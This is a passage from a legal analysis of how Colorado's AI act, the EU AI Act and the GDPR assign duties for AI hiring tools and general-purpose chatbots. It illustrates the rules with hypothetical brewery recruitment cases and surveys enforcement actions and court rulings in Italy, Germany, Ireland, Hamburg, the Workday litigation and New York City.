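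Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. In July, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, in asking the Department to close loopholes in the act's text. At the hearing on 26 October, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step, but its counsel, Kara Williams, warned that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The same criticism applies to the chatbot exclusion, but the attorney general may have little room to fix it by rule because it is in the statute. A rule could still clarify that an employee's intention counts.

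By early December 2026, there were no reports that the Colorado attorney general had adopted final rules. The deadline is 1 January 2027, according to the office's official rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups complained at the October hearing about the short time for compliance and possible conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication. In its cover letter to the interim draft, the Department offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

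Davis Polk says the act takes effect on 1 January if the rulemaking is complete, but the act's effective-date clause contains no such condition. If the rules are late, the statute will apply without them, and employers would have to work out for themselves what "non-de minimis" means and whose intention counts. The act's notice and review duties can be enforced only by the attorney general, who must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation where that is possible. The brewery's applicants could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under the act.

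## How does the EU AI Act treat a system that can be used for almost anything?

A supplier can keep its chatbot outside Colorado's act by not marketing it for consequential decisions and by forbidding such decisions in its terms of use. The EU's AI Act also starts from what the supplier tells its customers. The Act takes its main terms from product-safety law, where a regulator has to know what a product is for before anyone uses it. The developer of a chat assistant can hardly specify a purpose, because customers use the assistant for almost everything.

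### Sorting systems by intended purpose

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which Article 6 divides into two groups. The first is AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The second is systems that the provider intends for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, policing, employment and access to essential services such as credit. The employment area includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's web summary, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

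A system's intended purpose is whatever its provider's documents and sales material specify, so providers classify their own systems, supervised by national authorities. They must do this before putting the systems on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to classify them. The Commission released the draft on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

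Under the draft, a CV filter is high-risk even if no employer has used it yet. Adding a human reviewer does not change its class, because the class depends on what the provider intended the filter to do. By contrast, a recruiter who properly reviews every application can take the decision outside the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules. In the AI Act, human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems.

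A provider can claim an exemption for a system on the Annex III list if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. The European Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. A recruitment tool qualifies if it checks applicants' bar membership numbers against the official register, arranges interviews, or sorts information from CVs into a searchable database, but not if it scores or ranks applicants. Ranking also counts as profiling, because it uses applicants' personal data to predict how they would perform at work, and systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

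The draft also treats tools that help applicants tailor their CVs to an advert as outside the recruitment category, because the employer doesn't control them. If an applicant polished a CV with a general assistant and the brewery's manager ranked it with the same assistant, only the manager's use would be on the high-risk list.

### Why the 2021 proposal had no place for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by intended purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A language model whose developer named no particular use matched none of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, so the developer had no high-risk duties. Most of its customers had none either. A company took on a provider's duties if it changed the purpose of a system that was already high-risk, but not if it gave a high-risk purpose to a system outside that class. If a manager had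 used such a chatbot to rank job applicants, neither the developer nor the manager's company would have had a provider's duties.

The Council of the EU tried to fill the gap in its negotiating position of December 2022, adopted within a week of ChatGPT's release. The position would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes. Providers could have avoided these requirements by explicitly excluding all such uses, if they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

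In the final Act, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models and extended the rule on changed purposes to systems outside the high-risk class. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### What the chapter on models requires

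Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give integrators the information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

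The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10<sup>23</sup> training operations as a rule of thumb for recognising a general-purpose model. The Act itself sets a higher threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which a model is presumed to have "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are great enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold that do.

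None of these duties depends on what customers do with the model. A developer whose model took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train must produce the same documentation whether customers use it to write poems or to reject job applicants, and the chapter gives those applicants no rights.

An integrator can become a model provider by modifying someone else's model. Under the July 2025 guidelines, the indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the integrator cannot find out how much computation that was, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other. An integrator that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

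Few integrators will reach a third of the computation used to train the original model. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, an integrator adjusting all its parameters would have to train it on another 5 trillion to reach a third. If the maker of the CV filter fine-tuned the model on 100,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each, it would use 100 million tokens, which is 1/50,000 of that amount.

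The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification matters, since a little fine-tuning can change which applicants the model ranks highest. This causes little harm in hiring, because the maker of a CV filter is the provider of a high-risk system whether or not it also counts as the provider of a model.

### Can a provider exclude high-risk uses in its terms?

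Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines covers providers like the developer in the pasted-CVs case, whose policy forbids assessing job applicants but whose website recommends the assistant for human resources. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where the system can perform them and people can be expected to try. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

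DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says the paragraph in effect presumes that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and that providers can rebut this only by excluding high-risk uses in all their documents. The firm thinks this requirement may be hard to meet.

The brewery's case would depend on what the website means by "human resources". If the website shows the assistant drafting a job description from a recruiter's own list of qualifications, it promotes a use that the Commission would exempt. If it shows the assistant shortlisting candidates, the policy will not help the developer. The policy is also too narrow, as it may be in Colorado, because it does not exclude marking exams or assessing borrowers, both of which are on the Annex III list. Read literally, paragraph 12 makes the whole assistant high-risk because of those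 omissions, even though the developer excluded hiring.

The argument for paragraph 12 is that, without it, a provider could avoid duties by being vague about what its product is for. A company that sells its product as a CV filter takes on the full set of duties, so a company that sells the same capability as part of a general-purpose tool should take on at least some of them.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider has specified. It has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose that a provider can predict. The Commission now treats some of those uses as part of the intended purpose because they are foreseeable, which is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act.

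The EU's Court of Justice has also given the maker's intention great weight in medical device law, from which the term comes. In *Brain Products* (2012), a company sold equipment that recorded electrical signals from the body, including the brain, and said it was not for medical use. A competitor argued that it still needed certification as a medical device. The Court held that such a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The ruling does not settle how to treat a manufacturer that says nothing about medical use, but it gives developers an argument against paragraph 12.

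If the paragraph remains, most developers will probably exclude every Annex III use in all their documents, which is much cheaper than meeting the high-risk requirements for eight areas. The customer would then be responsible for any excluded use, if anyone were.

### Does the manager's ranking make the brewery a provider?

Suppose the developer has done exactly that, so the assistant is not high-risk, and the manager ranks the 60 CVs anyway. Under Article 25, an organisation takes on a provider's duties in any of three situations:

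- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it modifies the intended purpose of a system outside the high-risk class, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that the system becomes high-risk.

Only the change of purpose could apply here. The new provider would be the brewery, since the manager was acting for it.

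It is unclear whether typing a request into a chat window modifies a system's purpose. DLA Piper argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose by deciding on its specific use, and so may take on a provider's duties. That reasoning conflicts with the Act's definition, under which the provider defines the purpose. The conclusion could still be right, because Article 25 expressly covers deployers of general-purpose systems, and they rarely change a chat assistant except by using it for something new.

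However, the Act distinguishes between misusing a system and changing its purpose. If every high-risk misuse of a chat assistant also changed its purpose, the distinction would disappear for general-purpose systems. On this narrower reading, the manager misused a product that was not high-risk. The brewery would become a provider only if it did something more lasting, such as saving a ranking prompt for all its HR staff or writing the assistant into its recruitment procedure. The narrower reading seems to fit the text better, but under it the high-risk rules would not protect the 60 applicants.

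The broader reading would give the brewery duties it could not perform. Before the manager asked for the ranking, the brewery would have needed a risk-management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, a CE mark and an entry in the EU's database. It knows almost nothing about how the developer trained the model. Article 25 requires the original provider to help a new one, but not if that provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that makes the brewery the provider would therefore also release the developer from helping it. This reading would in practice ban employers from ranking applicants with a general assistant. That may be sensible, since employers can buy products made for the task, but they would have trouble finding the ban in the text.

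If the developer's marketing had already made the assistant high-risk, the rule on changed purposes would not apply, because it covers only systems that are not already high-risk. The developer would be the provider and the brewery a deployer, with much lighter duties. The brewery is therefore better off with a developer whose marketing contradicts its policy than with one that consistently excludes hiring.

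The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are to explain when each of the three situations arises.

### The screening product and the hiring agent

The CV filter raises none of these difficulties. The integrator markets it for filtering applications, and that sales material is enough to make it high-risk. One of the draft's examples is a nearly identical tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores or rankings. That tool is high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because they use its output as a primary basis for their decisions.

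As the provider, the integrator must assess and reduce the filter's risks, use suitable data, document and test the filter, and design it so that people can oversee it. As the deployer, the brewery must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the filter, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the filter. The model developer must give the integrator documentation about the model even if it doesn't know that the product is for hiring, whereas in Colorado the developer might have no duties to the integrator.

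The integrator cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting the filter into separate modules for extracting data, scoring and sorting. The European Commission would assess systems together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same principle to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A separate scheduling tool would be exempt, but the hiring agent's interview bookings are not, because they are tied to its choice of whom to interview. The draft also lists tools that search professional sites and produce a shortlist of possible candidates, as the agent did on the networking site.

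An agent sold for recruitment is therefore high-risk. A general office agent with access to the company's mailbox and calendar raises the same uncertainty as the chat assistant, but a single instruction to it can start the whole recruitment process.

### One company, two sets of roles

The table compares the companies' likely roles under the GDPR and the AI Act. "Consistent exclusion" means that all the developer's documents exclude every high-risk use.

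| Company and case | Role under the GDPR | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Brewery, screening product | Controller | Deployer of a high-risk system |
| Integrator, screening product | Processor for scoring, controller for improving the filter | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Model developer, screening product | Further processor for the CVs, controller for training | Provider of a general-purpose model |
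| Brewery, pasted CVs, consistent exclusion | Controller | Provider of a high-risk system, or user of one outside that class |
| Brewery, pasted CVs, assistant marketed for shortlisting | Controller | Deployer of a high-risk system |
| Model developer, pasted CVs, consistent exclusion | Processor for the CVs, controller for training | Provider of the model and of an assistant that is not high-risk |
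| Model developer, pasted CVs, assistant marketed for shortlisting | Processor for the CVs, controller for training | Provider of the model and of a high-risk system |

The integrator is in the most awkward position, because when the filter scores a CV, the GDPR treats it as a processor acting on the brewery's instructions, while the AI Act gives it more duties than any other company involved. Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the integrator, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. To find out whether the filter marks people down for a year lost to illness, the integrator would want scores, hiring outcomes and some way of telling who had been ill. But under the GDPR a processor may not use its customer's data for its own purposes.

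The conflict can probably be resolved, because the GDPR allows processing that EU law requires. The integrator could act as a controller for the monitoring and rely on Article 72 of the AI Act. Its contract with the brewery would have to reflect this, and someone would have to tell the applicants about the monitoring. The contract now lets the integrator keep data "to improve the product", which is broader than anything Article 72 requires, so the integrator could not justify all of its reuse this way.

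Data about illness need a further justification because they are sensitive. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, extends the legal basis for this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). When the Omnibus was still a proposal, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported its aim of making the Act easier to apply but asked for stronger safeguards for fundamental rights (EDPB, *114th Plenary meeting*, 2026).

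Regulators have said little so far about how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. The EDPB has said that a provider's declaration of compliance with data protection law is not conclusive. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. An employer could buy a CV filter that complies with the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR by letting it reject applicants without human involvement.

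The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR overlap. In March 2026, a Commission official said the guidelines would not wait for the amending laws (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* expected a first draft soon and possibly a final version by the end of the year. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a comparison of the two laws last updated in late October, still finds tension and even inconsistency between them, and attributes this to the AI Act being based on product safety and the GDPR on a fundamental right.

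### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation from the deployer, in this case the brewery, of the part an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III high-risk system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects on the person or similarly significantly affect them, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

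Article 86 covers some cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not, because the decision need not be solely automated. Suppose the filter gives an applicant 62 points, and the recruiter reads the CV, considers the score and rejects the applicant. The recruiter's review probably takes the decision outside Article 22, so the applicant loses the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic involved. Article 86 would still apply if the recruiter based the rejection partly on the score. It is unclear how much the score must contribute, and a recruiter can always say that the rejection was based on the CV alone.

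If the recruiter never opened the folder containing an applicant's file, Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies to that applicant. Article 86 of the AI Act would then not apply, because it covers only cases where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The applicant would rely instead on the GDPR and on the explanation that the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling requires.

Unlike the GDPR, however, Article 86 depends on the high-risk class. In the pasted-CVs case, the applicants have a right under Article 86 if the developer advertised the assistant for shortlisting, or if the manager's ranking changed its purpose. If the developer excluded high-risk uses everywhere and the ranking was misuse, they have no such right. An applicant would have to study the developer's sales material to find out. Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether anyone at the brewery considered their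 application, which the brewery knows.

The contrast is sharpest when a manager reads every CV carefully but is swayed by the system's ranking. Article 22 of the GDPR would then protect none of the applicants. They would depend entirely on Article 86 of the AI Act, and whether it applied would depend on how a company they had never dealt with described its product.

### The AI Omnibus and the new dates

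The high-risk rules for employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules were due to apply. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

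One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they had published only one by October 2026, on quality management. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not create that presumption.

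Other parts of the Omnibus took effect sooner, including a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. Orrick also notes that the Omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, a larger enforcement role. The Commission had proposed putting the office in charge of systems whose provider also trained the underlying model. The brewery's chat assistant is such a system, but the CV filter is not.

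The brewery's applicants probably cannot use the right to an explanation in Article 86 until December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, so, read on its own, the article has applied since August 2026. But the right requires a system that Article 6(2) classifies as high-risk, and the Commission's draft treats Article 6(2) as postponed too.

Some may not be able to use it even then. Under Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the rules started only if their design later changes significantly. The Commission's May draft still gives the original cut-off of 2 August 2026, but the exemption would make little sense unless the cut-off moved with the start date. If it did move, an integrator that launched its CV filter in 2026 could keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements as long as it did not significantly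 change the design. Makers of such products often replace the underlying model, and the Act does not say whether putting a new model behind the same scores and pass mark is a significant design change.

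## What have regulators and courts done with these definitions so far?

Regulators and courts have begun to apply these definitions to companies, but several of the best-known cases ended on other grounds, such as which country's regulator was in charge. In some, one side conceded the definition, and in others the judge left it open.

### Italy's fines and the legal ground for training

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, after a data breach. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal ground for training ChatGPT's models before training began. It also faulted OpenAI for its privacy notice, its lack of age checks, and its failure to report the breach or run a public information campaign. It ordered OpenAI to pay for a six-month campaign on radio,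 on television, in newspapers and online.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was no longer the competent regulator. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that processes data across several EU countries answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main establishment. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. According to ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*, OpenAI then moved its European service to an Irish subsidiary, effective 15 February 2024. The Irish regulator recognised the establishment the same day. The Garante had opened its case in January.

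The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before the move, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion to hold that competence can change until a regulator adopts its final decision. It added that if competence depended on the type of breach, a judge would have to examine the merits before knowing whether the regulator could act.

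The court did not decide the nine other grounds OpenAI had raised, including one on the legal basis for training. Its published reasons concern only competence, although the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, described it as overturning the substance of the decision. The Garante could still appeal as of March, and no reports had emerged by early December that it had.

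The ruling lets a company under investigation change its regulator by setting up a subsidiary before the decision. The first regulator must hand over its file, so the investigation continues, but the new regulator may be slower or more lenient.

The Garante has also fined two makers of companion chatbots. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the US company behind Replika. Luka appealed. The EDPB lists breaches including processing without a valid legal ground, poor information for users and inadequate data protection by design. A separate investigation is to cover the legal grounds for the rest of the system's life cycle, including how Luka trained the model.

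In July 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the operator of Character.AI €158,000, as Radiocor reported in *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). The fine was for a deficient privacy notice, weak age checks, and delays in assessing the risks and appointing an EU representative. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies without an establishment in the EU, so Character.AI probably could not have used the argument that won OpenAI its case.

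Both companion-chatbot fines concern how a company ran a service for its own users, where it is fairly clear who the controller is. They offer little guidance for a company like the brewery, which uses another firm's assistant on people who never signed up for it.

### Meta's training on public posts

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne issued the most detailed European ruling on training a general-purpose model. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent injunction, which the court refused after a summary review. In that review, Meta only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not.

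Meta accepted that the posts contained personal data, and the court treated Meta as the controller, so neither definition caused difficulty. The court did not have to decide whether the trained model would contain personal data. It observed that a model normally consists only of parameters for calculating probabilities and is not an archive. But it accepted that a model might "remember" personal details and reveal them, and it included this risk when weighing the interests involved.

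The main question was whether Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Meta had described an assistant that would answer questions in real time, help plan holidays, draft text and create images, adapted to regional customs. The court found this specific enough. The description resembles the lists of capabilities that the CNIL accepts as a purpose, but the court assessed it as a statement of Meta's interest because the association had not made purpose limitation a main part of its case.

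The association also argued that Meta had to show it needed every item of data. The court replied that nobody could meet such a requirement, and that it would make legitimate interests useless as a ground for training. The court found no equally effective alternative, such as synthetic data, that it could rely on in urgent proceedings.

In weighing the interests, the court considered only the training. It regarded harms from later use, such as disinformation, as too uncertain, and thought people could challenge them separately. This favours developers, because the harm to the brewery's applicants occurs entirely in later use.

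The court held that users could expect such training only for posts published from 26 June 2024, when Meta had first said it would start. For older posts, it relied on users' ability to object or make their posts private. People who appear in somebody else's posts can do neither, but the court considered the intrusion fairly minor given Meta's other safeguards.

The court's reasoning on sensitive data is the most open to challenge. Suppose a neighbour writes in a public post that Anna Keller is in hospital. The GDPR generally prohibits processing health data, and the court accepted that Meta's dataset would contain such posts and that people in Keller's position had not made the information public themselves. But it held that the prohibition would apply only once they asked Meta to remove the data, an idea it took from a 2019 ruling on search engines by the EU's Court of Justice. It also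 reasoned that Europe could not become a leader in AI, as the AI Act intends, if a literal reading of the GDPR made training on mass data impossible.

A search engine can remove a result on request, but a developer can hardly remove a fact from a trained model. The court acknowledged this and relied on Meta's statement that it would leave such data out of future training, so that the information would fade. It also said that a court hearing the full case might have to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The needs of AI training changed how the court read an older privacy rule, which is an early example of the effect Teubner predicted.

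*AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) criticises the court for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had issued the night before the hearing. Pesch spoke to two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side. Both said that Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the regulator that had argued most clearly that language models contain no personal data, gave up that view and announced urgent measures against Meta. The commissioner dropped those measures after the ruling.

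A Dutch foundation brought a second urgent case in Schleswig-Holstein, but the court dismissed it in August 2025 because the matter was not urgent enough. The Cologne ruling is final, but the parties can still bring a full action, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. Meta began the training on 27 May 2025.

### Grok and the company that answers for it

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has opened two inquiries into X's Irish company over Grok, xAI's model family. The regulator had already taken X to the Irish High Court in 2024 over training on users' posts, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August that year.

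In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced an inquiry into whether X lawfully and transparently processed European users' public posts to train Grok. The inquiry covers only the training data that X's Irish company controlled, so the regulator can act against that company without first resolving the difficult question of who is the controller for the rest of the dataset.

The second inquiry will probably have to deal with that question. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened it in February 2026, after reports that X users could prompt the Grok account to generate sexualised images of real people, including children. The inquiry covers the GDPR's basic principles, the legal ground for processing, data protection by design and the duty to assess risks in advance.

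A user chooses the person and writes the prompt, xAI's model generates the image, and X publishes it, so each of them influences the processing. The *Russmedia* ruling would help the regulator hold X responsible, because the Court treated a marketplace as a controller for an advert that someone else wrote. X has a weaker defence than the marketplace if the image appears under the service's own Grok account. Whether xAI is also a controller matters to every developer whose model produces harmful content at a customer's request.

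Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) note in *X faces formal Irish data-protection probe over Grok's sexualized images* that the European debate about Grok had focused on the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and the AI Act. The AI Act was of limited use because neither the Commission's power to fine model developers nor the ban on systems that generate such sexualized images applied yet. The GDPR covered the conduct in February because the images showed identifiable people, and the regulator did not have to classify the model.

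### False statements about named people

Chatbots can also invent facts about people, and the privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI for this. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could only filter answers, which would also have blocked other information about the person. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, was on behalf of a man who ChatGPT falsely said had murdered two of his children. The invented story included correct details, such as the number and sex of his children and his home town.

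The GDPR's definition of personal data covers false statements about an identifiable person as well as true ones, and the GDPR gives that person a right to have false ones corrected. The definition therefore works well for a model's answers. Finding what to correct is harder, because a model can assemble a false sentence from fragments that were each harmless or correct.

Pesch argues that anyone worried about models repeating their training data should be even more worried about them generating false information. Without full access to the training data, an outsider can hardly tell whether a model has memorised an error or made one up. This matters because the developer could drop a web page containing the error from future training, but if the model made the error up, the developer can only change how the model behaves or block the answer.

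Neither the Rome court nor the Cologne court ruled on accuracy. OpenAI's European establishment is now in Ireland, so by the Rome court's reasoning the Irish regulator should lead on both complaints.

### Hamburg's fine for unexplained refusals

Hamburg's regulator has applied the definition of an automated decision to a financial company. On 30 September 2025, it announced a fine of €492,000 against the company, whose software had rejected some credit card applications without human involvement. When applicants asked why, the company replied with standard phrases, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

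Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) describes the breach as a failure to meet the company's duties towards these applicants. The regulator fined the company for its poor explanations, and the automated decision triggered the duty to explain. The regulator could easily establish that there had been such a decision, because each applicant had asked for one thing, a card, and the software had refused it at an identifiable moment.

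The brewery in the pasted-CVs case also sent standard refusals, so its letters would look much like the company's. But the brewery could argue that its manager made the choice. A case over the integrator's filter would be closer to the Hamburg case, because the filter's records show which CVs went into the folder the recruiter seldom opened.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

The most important US case about hiring software uses none of the new AI definitions. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The case concerns rejections by more than a hundred companies.

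US anti-discrimination laws mainly bind employers, and Mobley did not claim that Workday would employ him. He first argued that Workday acted as an "employment agency". Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* reports that the court dismissed that version of his complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. Mobley then argued that Workday was an indirect employer or the agent of the employers that used its software.

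The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agent argument at this stage in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Three federal laws, on discrimination in general, disability and age, define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes Judge Rita Lin's reasoning that employers cannot escape liability by delegating their traditional functions, such as hiring, to someone else. Mobley had plausibly claimed that Workday's customers did this by letting its tools reject candidates or move them on to an interview. The judge distinguished this from software that mechanically applies the employer's own criteria.

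This test depends on the function the employer handed over. A court can apply it without deciding whether Workday processed data on instructions, whether its software met a statutory definition of AI, or how its terms of use described the product. The EU Court's approach in *SCHUFA* is similar in that respect, and it also covered the company whose assessment others followed.

In the hiring cases, the test clearly fits the integrator. Its filter screens applicants using fixed instructions that the brewery has never seen, and the pass mark determines whose CV a recruiter reads. The test fits the company running the hiring agent even better, because that agent chose the interviewees and sent the refusals. The developer of the chat assistant would have a better defence, because a legal agent normally has to agree to act for somebody and the developer's policy prohibited this kind of work. An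 applicant could still sue the brewery, which is an employer whatever tool its manager used.

Since 2024 the dispute has moved to how many people can sue together. In May 2025 the court preliminarily certified the age claims as a "collective", so other applicants could be notified and join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says the group may include millions of people. In 2026 the court ruled on further attempts to dismiss claims. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks the order of 6 March changed very little. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported in June that the judge had again refused to dismiss the claims.

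In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify broader classes (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the case involves three different features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. To belong to the collective, an applicant must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did.

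The argument about configuration resembles a processor's argument that its customer is in charge. The argument about evidence is a more serious problem for the applicants. Under the agent theory, they avoid disputes over how to define the software, but they still have to prove that it affected them, and most of that evidence is in the records of Workday and its customers. Colorado's proposed presumption of material influence would address this by making the employer produce the records.

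If Workday wins, the applicants would have to sue individually. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the court will hear the motion on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. That rule likewise applies without settling the vendor's role.

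### xAI's suit against Colorado

In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI act, and the US Justice Department intervened against the state. The act was due to apply from 30 June, but the legislature replaced it in May, so its definitions of developer, deployer and consequential decision never bound anyone.

Any pause in enforcing the 2024 act therefore has no practical effect now. A new challenge would have to address the 2026 act, which consists mostly of duties to inform people. Arguments against the repealed duties may not apply to the 2026 act, but arguments against what companies must tell applicants could.

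### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City has regulated hiring software through a special definition for longer than any other jurisdiction. Its Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers any "automated employment decision tool". A tool meets this definition if it uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary hiring or promotion decisions.

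An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. An employer meets that test only if it relies on the output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law does not cover a recruiter who gives a score the same weight as each of four other factors, and only the recruiter knows the weights.

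Wright and colleagues measured the result in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 student investigators look at the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports, covering fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have used one and decided that it did not substantially assist them, and some may have ignored the law or followed legal advice to keep a poor audit result private. Outsiders cannot tell compliance from evasion because the law lets users judge whether it applies to them without recording that judgement. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

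New York State's comptroller then audited the city department that enforces the law and published the findings in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. The auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

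The last comparison is the most useful because two public bodies applied the same definition to the same employers and reached very different numbers. Part of the gap may reflect how thoroughly each looked, and the auditors counted potential violations, which the department might have cleared after asking the employers. But if officials differ by this much, an employer that wants to avoid the law can probably find a reasonable argument that it isn't covered.

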